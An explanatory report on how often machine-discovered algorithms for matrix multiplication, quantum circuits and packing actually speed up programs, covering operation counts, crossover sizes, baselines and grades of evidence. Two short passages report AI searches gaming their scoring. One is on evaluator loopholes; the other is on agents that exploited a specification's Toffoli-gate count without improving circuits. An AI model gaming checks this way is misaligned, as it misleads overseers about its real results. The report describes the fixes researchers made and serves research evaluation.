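# How often algorithms discovered by machines make real programs faster

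## What counts as a discovery and what counts as a speedup

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that a computer follows to turn an input into an output, for example to sort a list or multiply two tables of numbers. People wrote nearly all the algorithms in use today, but since 2022 AI systems have also found new ones for matrix multiplication, sorting, packing problems and the low-level code that runs neural networks. A machine-discovered algorithm is a procedure, or a decisive part of one, that an automated search found and no person wrote.

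Some of these discoveries make programs run faster. Others are also called "faster algorithms" but only reduce the number of arithmetic steps or improve a mathematical bound, without speeding up any existing program.

### Operation counts and running time

The operation count of an algorithm is the number of arithmetic steps or instructions it uses, regardless of how long they take. Wall-clock time is the time a program takes on a real machine. Operation counts are appealing because anyone can check them on paper and they hold for every computer. They also used to track running time fairly well, but on modern processors they often don't.

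Memory traffic is usually the main reason an algorithm with fewer operations doesn't run faster. A processor can multiply two numbers in a few cycles (ticks of its clock), while fetching a number from main memory can take hundreds. Processors therefore keep recent data in caches, which are small, fast memories on the chip. A program that does more arithmetic on cached data can easily beat one that does less but repeatedly fetches from main memory. An algorithm with an irregular pattern of steps may also be unable to use vector instructions, which apply one operation to many numbers at once, often eight or sixteen. In sorting and searching, branch prediction matters as well. At each "if", the processor guesses which way the program will go and starts working ahead. A wrong guess typically wastes ten or twenty cycles, so a longer routine without branches can be faster than a shorter one with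 many.

Matrix multiplication illustrates the problem. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and the textbook method for multiplying two 2×2 matrices takes 8 multiplications and 4 additions. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes 7 multiplications and 18 additions. For single numbers, that raises the total from 12 operations to 25. But the four entries can themselves be blocks of numbers, and multiplying two large blocks takes far more operations than adding them. With m×m blocks, the textbook method takes 16m³ − 4m² operations and one round of Strassen's takes 14m³ + 11m². Strassen's method therefore takes fewer operations when m is at least 8, which means matrices of 16×16 or larger.

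On real machines the break-even point is much higher. The extra additions read and write memory, while the standard library routine, GEMM (general matrix multiplication, supplied by chip makers and others), keeps most of its work in the caches and vector units. Specialists have spent decades optimizing GEMM. Kazushige Goto became well known for hand-written matrix code that outperformed the best compiler-generated code.

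Which operations the count includes also matters. In May 2025 Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve, a system that had found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method needs. Those are multiplications of complex numbers, and the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2025) pointed out in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* that each takes three multiplications of real numbers. Davis, who disclaims expertise in the area, estimates that AlphaEvolve's method needs between 50 and 144 real multiplications when the matrices hold real numbers, as they do in many applications.

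### Crossover sizes and galactic algorithms

Theorists mostly compare algorithms by how fast the number of steps grows with the input size n, ignoring constant factors. The textbook method for multiplying matrices takes on the order of n³ steps, while Strassen's method, applied recursively to blocks, takes about n^2.81. An asymptotic gain is an advantage like this one, which grows with the input size and may appear only at sizes nobody uses. *Galactus the Devourer* (Recht, 2026) recounts how this habit developed. In 1965 the mathematician Jack Edmonds wanted to call one of his algorithms efficient, found that the word had no agreed meaning, and proposed a bound on running time that must hold for every input size. He worried, though, that a rigid criterion would count against many good practical methods.

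The overhead of an asymptotically faster algorithm determines how large the input must be before it saves time. Suppose an old method takes n³ steps on a matrix with n rows and a new one takes c × n^2.81, where c is the overhead. The new method is faster only when n is above roughly c^5.19. That crossover is about 36 rows if c is 2, 4,200 if c is 5, and 155,000 if c is 10. A single matrix with 155,000 rows takes up about 190 gigabytes of memory.

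The computer scientists Richard Lipton and Ken Regan call an algorithm "galactic" if its crossover lies beyond any input people will ever have. AI systems produced several candidates in late 2026. In *What AI math is like* (2026), Vitalik Buterin lists a method for multiplying integers in fewer than n log n steps, a matrix method with exponent 9/4, a faster-than-exponential algorithm for satisfiability and a quantum attack on lattices. He judges that most, but not all, of the recent results appear galactic.

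He explains where the huge sizes in the integer method come from. The algorithm arranges a number's digits in a grid with many axes, each with a different prime length, and processes all the axes at once. The saving appears only when the grid has many axes and there are a great many such grids to process together. Because no prime can appear twice, the grids grow quickly. A grid with ten axes holds at least about 6.5 billion values, the product of the ten smallest primes.

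The satisfiability result is more extreme. Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true, and the obvious method tries every choice. Recht asked ChatGPT about OpenAI's algorithm and learned that it also tries every choice unless the formula has more than 10^(10^25) variables, which is far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the universe.

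The newer encryption standards rely on lattice problems, and Anthropic's algorithm solves some of them faster than earlier methods when a parameter called the degree is extremely large. The standards fix the degree at 256, 512 or 1024, which is far too small for the algorithm to help an attacker, as Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*.

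A galactic result may still become useful. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, accepted that the lattice algorithm's constants make it impractical but added that constants "can be and very often are improved". In a later update, which Tsai (2026) quotes in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, he noted that the computation required also grows exponentially with a second parameter, the lattice's rank. Low-density parity-check codes, which correct errors in transmitted data, are a precedent for his optimism about constants. Robert Gallager devised them in 1960, but engineers largely ignored them because decoding took too much computation for the hardware of the day. Researchers rediscovered them in 1996, and many systems now use them.

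Matrix multiplication may be at the start of a similar process. OpenAI's exponent-9/4 method dates from the beginning of October 2026, and Shpilka (2026) published *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* later that month. In November, OpenAI released a 111-page preprint claiming that 9/4 is the best possible exponent, which Maier (2026) discusses in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. But even an optimal exponent doesn't determine the crossover size, which also depends on the constant factor.

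### From a faster routine to a faster program

A routine can run faster and still make little difference to the program it belongs to. Suppose a program runs for 100 seconds and spends 40 of them in a kernel, a small routine that takes much of a program's running time, such as a matrix product. Doubling the kernel's speed cuts its time to 20 seconds and the program's to 80, which makes the program 1.25 times as fast. Even if the kernel took no time, the program would still need 60 seconds.

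The general rule is Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl. If a kernel takes up a fraction p of the running time and becomes s times as fast, the whole program becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. In the example p is 0.4 and s is 2.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), which announced the system of that name, reports that a 23% speedup of one matrix kernel cut the training time of Gemini, Google's language model, by 1%. By Amdahl's law, the kernel must have taken up only about 4 or 5 percent of the training time. The 1% is the end-to-end gain, the saving in the whole job, and it is more informative than the 23%. On a training run of that size, it may be worth more than a tenfold speedup of a program that few people run.

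Announcements give speedups as percentages in two ways, sometimes without making clear which one applies. A program that is 50% faster does 1.5 times as much work per second, so it finishes in two thirds of the time. A program that takes 50% less time is twice as fast.

### How the searches work

Most machine-discovered algorithms of recent years come from one of two methods. The first is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. Researchers turn the design of an algorithm into a game for one player. The position on the board (the "state") records what remains to compute, or the partial program so far. Each move (an "action") adds one step, so the list of moves in a successful game is the algorithm. The score (the "reward") usually drops with every step, which favors short solutions, or rises with measured speed. A neural network estimates which moves are promising,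 and a tree search tries several continuations before the player chooses one. After many games, the network trains on the results and plays the next round better.

*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) describes DeepMind's AlphaTensor as playing a game in which each move is one multiplication. In AlphaDev, a later DeepMind system for sorting, each move adds one machine instruction. The drawback is that every new kind of problem needs a new game. Davis says DeepMind conceded that AlphaTensor was a dead end, because the team could not extend it beyond matrix multiplication.

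Evolutionary code search, the method behind AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), starts from a working program, which can be crude. A person supplies this program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator function that runs each candidate program and returns one or more scores.

1. The system draws a parent program from a database, along with a few other good programs as inspiration.
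2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and any background that the user has added.
3. A language model proposes changes to the parent, as blocks of old code to find and new code to put in their place.
4. The system applies the changes and runs the evaluator on the result. Easy tests come first, so that bad candidates drop out cheaply.
5. Promising programs go into the database with their scores, and the loop starts again.

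FunSearch, DeepMind's predecessor to AlphaEvolve, needed millions of language-model samples and evolved 10 to 20 lines of code at a time. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples, can evolve hundreds of lines, and can spend about 100 hours of computing on evaluating a single candidate. The population of candidates can settle too early on variants of one idea, so many systems keep several separate populations, or "islands", as *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes. Outsiders can run such searches too. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) names OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve as open-source counterparts.

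The two methods are more alike than they look. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), a mathematics paper, treats AlphaEvolve as a reinforcement-learning environment, with the program as the state, an edit as the action and the evaluator's score as the reward. It also warns that the system optimizes whatever the evaluator measures. If the evaluator counts multiplications, the search finds algorithms that use fewer multiplications, but there is no reason to expect them to run faster. If it times a kernel on one chip, the search finds a kernel that suits that chip. If the evaluator has a loophole, the search may well find that first, which is why the pipeline in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) includes a second AI agent whose only task is to reject programs that exploit the scoring.

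### Older automated search

Taken literally, the definition of a machine-discovered algorithm includes work much older than today's AI. In 1987 Alexia Massalin built a "superoptimizer", a program that tried every short sequence of machine instructions until it found the shortest one that computed a given function. A quick probabilistic test eliminated most wrong candidates, and some of the programs it found used surprising bit manipulation. The approach works for short sequences without loops but is impractical for long ones. Autotuners, which became common in the 1990s, generate many variants of a routine, such as versions with different block sizes, time each on the user's own machine and keep the fastest. Numerical optimization is a related method, in which mathematicians treat the coefficients of a matrix algorithm as unknowns and a computer adjusts them until the error vanishes.

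In all three, a person lists the options from which the machine chooses. The newer systems can add options of their own, and that is the most useful place to draw the line, though it is a blurry one. Novikov and colleagues call AlphaEvolve a "code superoptimization agent". Its 48-multiplication recipe came from a numerical optimizer that AlphaEvolve had extensively rewritten. Its gain on the Gemini kernel came from better ways of cutting a large matrix product into pieces, a classic job for an autotuner. It is sensible to count a result as a discovery when the search produced steps or rules that no person had listed as options, and to treat a changed setting as tuning. By that standard, the Gemini kernel counts only if the search produced a new rule for cutting up the product, not if it merely picked better block sizes.

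### Baselines and the four grades

Every speedup is relative to a baseline, the existing program that the new one is compared with. Suppose that on some input a textbook matrix multiplication routine takes 60 seconds, GEMM, the library routine people actually use, takes 2, and a new routine takes 3. The new routine is 20 times as fast as the textbook one but takes 50% longer than GEMM. Only the comparison with GEMM matters to anyone with a program to run.

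Weak baselines are usually not obvious. The old program may run with default settings while the new one has had a thousand rounds of tuning, or it may run on one processor core while the new one uses several, or at higher numerical precision. The fair comparison for an AI-found kernel is often an autotuner given the same number of hours on the same machine. It also helps to test on inputs that the search didn't use for scoring, since the resulting program can be overfitted to those.

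Four grades sort the evidence for a discovery:

| Grade | Evidence | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Paper only | A better operation count or mathematical bound | Whether any program runs faster |
| Timed | The discoverers' own timing shows a gain | Whether the baseline was strong, and whether the gain survives on other machines |
| Confirmed | An outsider's timing against a strong baseline shows a gain | Whether anyone adopts it, and how much of a whole job it saves |
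| Deployed | The algorithm runs in production with a measured gain | How the operator measured it, since outsiders can seldom repeat the measurement |

These grades are different kinds of evidence more than steps in a ranking. An algorithm can be in production at a company without any outsider having timed it, or have a speedup that an outsider confirmed but nobody uses. An algorithm's grade can also change, as the history of Gallager's codes suggests.

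Failures mostly go unpublished, which also makes it hard to count how many discoveries reach each grade. DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems and improved on the best known answer in about a fifth of them. In June 2025 Davis noted that the team had published the statements of only the 13 problems with improvements. He asked for the rest, and for the human time, the number of attempts and the computing behind each result, successful or not.

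## Operation counts in matrix multiplication and quantum circuits

Matrix multiplication has the longest record of machine-found savings in operation count. Most of them extend the trick that Strassen published in 1969.

### Strassen's trick and tensor rank

Let A and B be 2×2 matrices with entries a11, a12, a21, a22 and b11, b12, b21, b22. The textbook method computes each entry of the result as a sum of two products, for example c12 = a11·b12 + a12·b22. Strassen's method computes all four entries from seven products, which Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, write out in this form:

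- p1 = a11 (b12 − b22)
- p2 = (a11 + a12) b22
- p3 = (a21 + a22) b11
- p4 = (a12 − a22)(b21 + b22)
- p5 = (a11 + a22)(b11 + b22)
- p6 = a22 (b21 − b11)
- p7 = (a21 − a11)(b11 + b12)

The results are c11 = p5 + p4 − p2 + p6, c12 = p1 + p2, c21 = p3 + p6 and c22 = p5 + p7 + p1 − p3. In c12, for example, the unwanted a11·b22 appears with a minus sign in p1 and a plus sign in p2, so it cancels. Every product has entries of A on the left and entries of B on the right, so the entries can be blocks, for which X·Y and Y·X usually differ.

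The search for other tricks of this kind can be stated as a problem about a tensor, here a three-dimensional table of numbers. For 2×2 matrices, the table is a 4×4×4 cube, with one axis for the entries of A, one for those of B and one for those of the result. A cell holds 1 if the product of its A entry and its B entry is a term in its result entry, and 0 otherwise, so eight of the 64 cells hold a 1. Each step of a scheme multiplies a weighted sum of A's entries by a weighted sum of B's entries and adds the product to the entries of the result, using a third set of weights. The three sets of weights determine a pattern in the cube called a rank-one tensor. A scheme with r of these steps is a set of r such patterns that add up to the cube, and the smallest possible r is the rank of the full tensor.

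The notation ⟨m×k×n:r⟩ means a method for multiplying an m×k grid of blocks by a k×n grid using r block products. Strassen's algorithm is ⟨2×2×2:7⟩. Applied recursively, a square scheme ⟨n×n×n:r⟩ multiplies large N×N matrices in a number of steps that grows as N^(log r / log n), so for a given n, fewer products mean a lower exponent. The minimum number of products, called the rank, is hard to find and is unknown even for 3×3 matrices.

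### AlphaTensor's game

*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind's AlphaTensor searched for these decompositions by playing a game. The board starts as the tensor. In each move, the player chooses three lists of weights, usually whole numbers from −2 to 2, and subtracts the corresponding rank-one pattern from the board. The player loses one point per move, and a player who runs out of moves loses further points depending on what remains on the board. The game ends when every cell is zero. The patterns then add up to the original tensor, so the scheme is correct for all matrices and needs no testing.

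The game is difficult because more than 10^12 moves are available in most of the interesting cases, compared with a few hundred in chess or Go. Fawzi and colleagues got around this partly by using training data that was very easy to generate. Splitting a given tensor into few patterns is very hard, but adding up random patterns is easy and produces a practice problem with a known solution. They also rewrote the target tensor in a random coordinate system before each game, so that the network received the same problem in many forms.

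AlphaTensor rediscovered Strassen's scheme and several others, and improved on some. It found a way to multiply a 4×5 matrix by a 5×5 matrix with 76 scalar multiplications, down from the previous best of 80. The team combined its schemes to lower the count for more than 70 sizes up to 12. A lower count for one shape is a modest gain, though. Used recursively, the 76-multiplication scheme has an exponent of about 2.82, slightly worse than the 2.81 of Strassen's method.

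### Forty-nine products, then 47, then 48

The 4×4 case attracted the most attention because Strassen's scheme, applied twice, takes 7×7 = 49 products, and nobody had improved on that number since 1969. For ordinary numbers, AlphaTensor found more than 14,000 essentially different ways to reach 49, but none with fewer products. It did find a scheme with 47 products in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. This arithmetic is used in coding theory and cryptography but not in scientific programs or neural networks, and nobody has turned the 47-product scheme into one for real numbers.

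In 2025, AlphaEvolve reduced the number of multiplications needed for two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers to 48. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that this result took 15 successive changes to the program, which affected the optimizer, starting weights, loss function and hyperparameter sweep. Dumas and colleagues report in a footnote that someone else had announced a similar result earlier.

Complex coefficients are inconvenient in practice because they can turn a calculation on real numbers into one on complex numbers. Dumas and colleagues removed them with a standard symmetry. For any invertible matrices U, V and W, the product A·B equals U·(U⁻¹AV)·(V⁻¹BW)·W⁻¹. Running a scheme on the two bracketed matrices and undoing the change at the end gives another scheme with the same number of products but different coefficients. This can make a simple scheme look complicated. For example, one such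 change fills Strassen's seven products with the imaginary unit. The question was whether AlphaEvolve's scheme was a simple one that had been changed in this way.

The 48-multiplication scheme can be rewritten without complex numbers. Its products fall into two families, one of 16 and one of 32, and the scheme's symmetries generate each family from a single member. The three mathematicians therefore needed only a change of coordinates that removed complex numbers from two products and four symmetries, and they found one. The resulting scheme has fractions such as 1/2 and 1/8 as coefficients, so it works in any number system that contains one half, including the real numbers, but not modulo 2. It also settles the doubt that Davis raised about real matrices by showing that 48 multiplications are enough for them too.

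For a single pair of 4×4 matrices of ordinary numbers, however, 48 wasn't a record. In 1970 Abraham Waksman published a method with 46 multiplications, which builds on an idea of Shmuel Winograd's. For ordinary numbers,

a1·b1 + a2·b2 = (a1 + b2)(a2 + b1) − a1·a2 − b1·b2.

Winograd's identity, a1·b1 + a2·b2 = (a1 + b2)(a2 + b1) − a1·a2 − b1·b2, has three products on the right instead of two. But a1·a2 involves only A and b1·b2 only B, so a program can compute each once and reuse it for a whole row or column. For 4×4 matrices, Winograd's method takes 32 + 16 = 48 products, and Waksman's takes 46. Both need b2·a2 to equal a2·b2, which generally isn't true when the entries are matrix blocks, so neither can call itself on smaller blocks. The machine-discovered 48-product scheme can, so its practical promise lies in large matrices.

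Programs can also find such schemes without neural networks. In *flip graph* search, a program repeatedly makes small changes to a valid scheme that keep it valid. If two products share a factor, say x·y and x·z, the program can replace the first with x·(y + z) and correct the weights of the second. The number of products stays the same, but occasionally two products end up sharing a second factor and merge into one. Perminov (2026), in *Fast matrix multiplication in small formats*, ran this search on machines from a 12-core laptop to a 96-core server and lowered the count for 79 formats. One of the resulting schemes, ⟨4×4×10:115⟩, has an exponent of 2.80478, just under Strassen's. Perminov also notes that schemes from AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve often contain fractions, large integers or complex numbers, which slow down real implementations. The flip-graph schemes often use only −1, 0 and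 1. The standard online catalogue, which Sedoglavic maintains, lists the best known count for 5,426 formats.

### Where 48 products overtake 49

With 48 products, the exponent falls from 2.8074 to 2.7925. The size at which that pays off depends on the additions. The scheme by Dumas and colleagues first came with a program of 315 additions, subtractions and scalings by a constant. If T(n) is the total number of operations for matrices with n rows, then

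T(n) = 48·T(n/4) + 315·(n/4)².

Each level of recursion has 48 times as many subproblems as the one above it, each with a sixteenth as many entries. Adding up the levels gives T(n) ≈ (1 + 315/(48 − 16))·n^2.7925, or 10.84·n^2.7925. The natural comparison is Winograd's variant of Strassen's scheme, which uses 15 additions and has a leading term of 6·n^2.8074.

The exponents differ by only 0.0149. The two terms are equal at a crossover size of (10.84/6)^67.2, or about 2×10^17 rows. A matrix of that size would have 4×10^34 entries, far more than all the computers in the world could store.

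The power of 67 also makes the crossover extremely sensitive to the constant. Dumas, Pernet and colleagues (October 2026), in *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4×4×4:48⟩ algorithms into practice*, found a version of the scheme that needs 204 extra operations instead of 315. They searched its equivalent forms for one in which many of the 48 products use a plain entry of A or B, which needs no addition. This reduced the constant by about a third, to 7.375, and the crossover from 2×10^17 to about one million.

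They also used alternative bases. The program converts the matrices once into a different coordinate system, where the algorithm needs fewer additions, and converts the result back at the end. This lowers the constant to 5.67, but the same technique lowers Strassen and Winograd's constant to 5.

| 48-product program | Its constant | Rival with 49 products | Rival's constant | Crossover (rows) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
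| 315 extra operations | 10.84 | Strassen–Winograd | 6 | 2×10^17 |
| 204 extra operations | 7.375 | Strassen–Winograd | 6 | 1.1 million |
| 204 extra operations | 7.375 | Shortest known 4×4 program | 5.73 | 24 million |
| Alternative bases | 5.67 | Strassen–Winograd, alternative bases | 5 | 4,500 |

The last figure is too optimistic, because the leading term leaves out the operations needed for conversion. In the best version, a 4×4 grid of results passes through an encoding with 32 numbers instead of 16. If the recursion runs all the way down on a matrix with 4,096 rows, the encoded result holds 32^6 numbers, about 1.1 billion, compared with 17 million entries in the matrix itself.

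The crossovers in the table also assume that both methods recurse down to single numbers, which no fast program does. Fast programs stop after a step or two and multiply the remaining blocks with GEMM. On blocks of m×m, one step of the 48-product scheme takes 48 products and 204 block operations, while the shortest 49-product program takes 49 products and 156 block operations. The new scheme thus saves one block product, worth 2m³ − m² operations, but adds 48m² operations. It comes out ahead once m reaches 25, which means matrices of only 100 rows. Even the first program, with its 315 block operations, comes out ahead above 320 rows.

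Realistically, the scheme starts to use fewer operations at a modest matrix size, but the saving is small. One product in 49 is about 2%, and at 1,000 rows the saving is 1.8%. A second step of the scheme would save at most another 2%. Timing tests are needed to show whether such a small saving outweighs the extra memory traffic. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) also point out, in *Towards automated generation of fast and accurate algorithms for recursive matrix multiplication*, that fast schemes of this kind are stable but make larger rounding errors than the textbook method.

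### The exponent ω

Theorists write ω (omega) for the smallest exponent that algorithms can reach or come arbitrarily close to, however large and complicated the scheme. It is at least 2, because the result alone has n² entries, and at most 2.8074, because Strassen's method reaches that exponent.

For about 40 years, every improvement to the bound on ω came from the *laser method*. It starts from a tensor that takes few operations to compute, usually one that Don Coppersmith and Winograd introduced, and raises it to a very high power. It then discards parts until the remainder splits into many separate matrix products, which together take no more operations than the full tensor power. The more products remain, the lower the bound on ω. Deciding what to discard is an optimization problem over probability distributions, and any valid solution proves a bound, even if it isn't optimal.

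The bound on the exponent fell only from 2.375477 in 1990 to 2.371339 in 2025. Barrier theorems help explain why. According to *Multiply n x n matrices in n^{2.371338} time*, an entry in an online list of open problems, the standard laser method can't get below 2.3725 with the Coppersmith–Winograd tensor, and even broad generalizations can't get below about 2.3078. The entry, last checked on August 10, 2026, suggested that machine-assisted search over the method's parameters might still find an improvement.

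In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026) lowered the upper bound on the exponent to 2.371177. They reformulated the problem so that graphics processors could solve a deeper version of it, with about 7 million adjustable numbers instead of 25,000. Ordinary gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, lowered the bound by 0.000097. AlphaEvolve then rewrote parts of the optimizer, which brought the total reduction to 0.000162. About 60% of the improvement therefore came before AlphaEvolve changed the code. People devised the steps of the laser method, and the search found better numbers for them, so this result is closer to tuning than to the discovery of a new procedure.

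If the old and new algorithms had equal constants, the lower exponent would reduce the operation count by a factor of n^0.000162. For a matrix with one million rows, that factor is 1.0022, a saving of about 0.2%. The actual constants are so large that nobody could run either algorithm.

Two more records for the upper bound on the matrix multiplication exponent followed in October. A public computational certificate gave 2.371169353, and Zadeh (2026), in *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization*, reached 2.37115924 with only 212,820 adjustable parameters. If the constants are again assumed equal, Zadeh's bound implies 0.025% fewer operations than AlphaEvolve's for matrices with one million rows.

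In the same week, OpenAI's proof that ω is at most 9/4 made the whole series obsolete. The old approach can't give a bound below 2.3078, so the proof of 2.25 needed a different approach. *What the Machine Invented (2026)*, a study of OpenAI's October release, describes the 13-page argument as non-constructive. It bounds every member of Strassen's "asymptotic spectrum", a family of quantities that together determine how many multiplications large tensor powers need. It doesn't build matrix products out of a tensor that needs fewer multiplications. A formal version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, confirms the bound. But according to the study, the argument yields "no competitive finite matrix size".

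OpenAI's proof covered the complex numbers. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) has since extended it to every field, that is, every number system in which division works, using a variant of an older tool of Coppersmith and Winograd's instead of the spectrum. Shpilka gave an explicit algorithm, and *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (2026) cites a "constructive and elementary" proof of the same bound. An explicit algorithm, unlike a pure existence proof, makes it possible to calculate a crossover.

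The potential gain is far larger than any in the laser-method series. With equal constants, an algorithm with exponent 2.25 would use about 2,200 times fewer operations than Strassen's on matrices with one million rows. If its constant were a billion times larger than Strassen's, though, it would use fewer operations only above roughly 10^16 rows.

If correct, OpenAI's November proof that the exponent ω can't go below 9/4 would refute the long-standing conjecture that ω equals 2. According to *OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication* (Faisal, 2026), the result covers every number system, and Maier reports that a computer has checked part of the proof. If the exponent can't be lowered further, later improvements can only come from the constants and from schemes of moderate size.

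Solomonik and Bläser (2026), in *Simultaneous Matrix Multiplication by Tensor Contraction Aggregation*, give explicit algorithms that compute several independent matrix products at once and have a lower exponent than Strassen's. They say these algorithms are far from the best bounds on ω but consider them potentially practical. Some of the variants that use fewer operations are approximate and keep only a half, a third or a quarter of the textbook method's accuracy.

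### Quantum circuits for machines not yet built

The effect of a lower operation count on running time is hardest to measure in quantum computing, because the machines that would run the programs don't exist. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1, and its programs are circuits of elementary operations called gates. Qubits are error-prone, so useful machines will have to combine many physical qubits into each reliable "logical" one. On such machines, the T gate needs far more resources than most other gates. Designers therefore often measure the resources a circuit needs by its spacetime volume, the number of logical qubits multiplied by the number of T gates.

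*Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues, November 2026) reported large reductions in that measure. Ordinary computers can't, in general, simulate quantum circuits with hundreds of qubits, so the search couldn't score candidates by running them. Instead, the team at Google specified each problem in Lean. AI agents running on Gemini 4 had to supply a circuit with proofs of its correctness and cost, and a separate program checked both proofs. The agents shared verified circuits and dead ends through a wiki, and teams of agents criticized one another's ideas in scheduled conferences.

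| Problem | Baseline cost | New cost | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arcsine with 25-bit inputs | over 1.08×10^8 | 3.70×10^5 | over 290-fold |
| Energy loss of particles in fusion fuel | 5.42×10^15 | 4.59×10^14 | 11.8-fold |
| Light-driven reaction of a 47-atom molecule | 4.98×10^15 | 6.06×10^14 | 8.2-fold |
| Energy levels of a drug-metabolizing enzyme | 1.09×10^12 | 4.37×10^11 | 2.5-fold |

The arcsine function is used to load data into a quantum computer. The baseline is the best published circuit for it, which dates from 2018 and is less accurate than the new one. Most of the gain came from making the search easier. The agents first used only gates that an ordinary computer can simulate, so each test took seconds. This stage alone reduced the number of qubits multiplied by the number of T gates to 4.15×10^5, about 1/260 of the baseline. Lifting the restriction and proving correctness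 in Lean reduced it by a further 11%, giving a final circuit with 100 qubits and 3,698 T gates.

The fusion task is to simulate how a fast alpha particle, released by a fusion reaction, loses energy as it passes through hydrogen fuel. The model has 218 electrons and 216 protons. The number of operations in the simulation grows with a bound on the strength of all the forces, and this bound must hold for every state the qubits can represent, including physically impossible ones. In the baseline, forces involving electrons made up more than 90% of the bound.

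The agents' circuit moves the electrons onto a grid in ordinary space before it applies these forces, so it can use the Pauli exclusion principle, which allows at most two electrons at a grid point. The circuit keeps the interaction small for states with three or more electrons at one point, so those impossible states no longer inflate the bound. It needs 12.8 times fewer steps, each with 1.42 times as many T gates, and uses 4,338 logical qubits instead of 5,650.

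The team was fairly careful with its baselines. The best published operation count for the enzyme was 2.26×10^12, and the team roughly halved it by applying other people's recent improvements to that design before comparing. The new circuit's reduction was 2.5-fold against this improved baseline and would have been about 5-fold against the published one. The new enzyme circuit relies mainly on a combination of two encodings that earlier researchers had suggested but not carried out.

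The fifth problem was parallel search, in which a quantum computer looks for marked items in a long list by running several queries at a time. The new circuits reduce the expected number of rounds by a factor of up to 2.57 for finding all the marked items and up to 1.22 for finding one. For finding all of them, the circuits beat the best known method whenever the list has at least two marked items. For finding one, they merely match it if queries run one at a time or the list has only one marked item.

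Other groups had similar results in October. *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models* (Gu, Kemeny and colleagues, 2026) applied evolutionary code search to eight circuit-design tasks. In seven, the search reduced both the number of qubits and the number of Toffoli gates, another resource-intensive operation. In the eighth, it found a new way to compute inverses in modular arithmetic, with a better trade-off between qubits and Toffoli gates. *Leveraging verifiable structure in quantum circuits to find more efficient compilations* (Khattar, Rubin and colleagues, 2026) proposed restricting the parts of a circuit that use the most resources to forms that an ordinary computer can check, as in the first stage of the arcsine search. The team, at Google, also published reference circuits for a public competition.

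This report grades all of these results as paper only, and they will remain so for some time. Current machines have hundreds to thousands of physical qubits, too few for many of the promising algorithms according to Anthropic's *Designing more efficient quantum circuits with Claude* (2026). The first error-corrected machines should manage about a million operations. One run of the improved fusion circuit needs roughly 10^11 T gates, and the full calculation takes 500 runs. Shirobokov and colleagues acknowledge that running on early hardware will require further improvements of several orders of magnitude.

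The Lean proofs make these counts more reliable than most, but a proof covers only what the specification says. Some agents exploited loopholes, such as the way a specification counted Toffoli gates, without improving the circuit. The researchers revised the specifications to close these loopholes. The researchers also left out the error-correcting code, the routing of qubits and their physical layout, all of which affect running time. Qubits will probably be scarcer than gates on early machines, and a design that runs many T gates in parallel would need a different measure. The circuit with the smallest spacetime volume may not be the fastest on the hardware engineers eventually build.

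## Combinatorial constructions, packing rules and solvers

Announcements of machine-discovered algorithms often mix operation counts, which describe procedures that somebody could run, with other kinds of results. A construction is a mathematical object, such as an arrangement of spheres, and has no running time. A heuristic is a rule of thumb for making decisions in a hard problem, and a better one gives better answers, usually in about the same time. A solver is a complete program that searches for an answer, so a better one can finish sooner.

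Of the three, only solvers can become faster in the ordinary sense. A better packing rule can save time indirectly, if it leaves less work for the system that uses it. A construction can't save time unless it is itself a method for computing something, as the 48-product matrix scheme is.

### Spheres, cap sets and a hit rate

The kissing problem asks how many spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In three dimensions the answer is 12. Isaac Newton thought so, but David Gregory suspected 13, and nobody proved Newton right until 1953. Mathematicians know the exact number only in dimensions 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 and 24. In 11 dimensions, the best known arrangement had 592 spheres until AlphaEvolve found one with 593.

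The result is a list of 593 points, the centers of the outer spheres, rather than a program to run. Each point must lie at distance 2 from the origin, and no two may be closer to each other than 2. A short program can check this by going through all 175,528 pairs.

Davis calculates that the extra sphere closed 0.36% of the gap between the previous record and 868, the best proved upper limit in 11 dimensions. The previous record came from a general study of symmetric arrangements and took up one paragraph of a 26-page paper. Davis, who admits he is an outsider, thought that approach looked more likely to lead to further results.

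FunSearch's best-known result is also a construction. A cap set is a set of points with coordinates 0, 1 or 2 in which no three points lie on a line (lines wrap around at the edges of the grid). In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, while the largest known before had 496. To find it, FunSearch evolved a short program that ranks the points and adds them in order. The program has to run only once, so its speed hardly matters.

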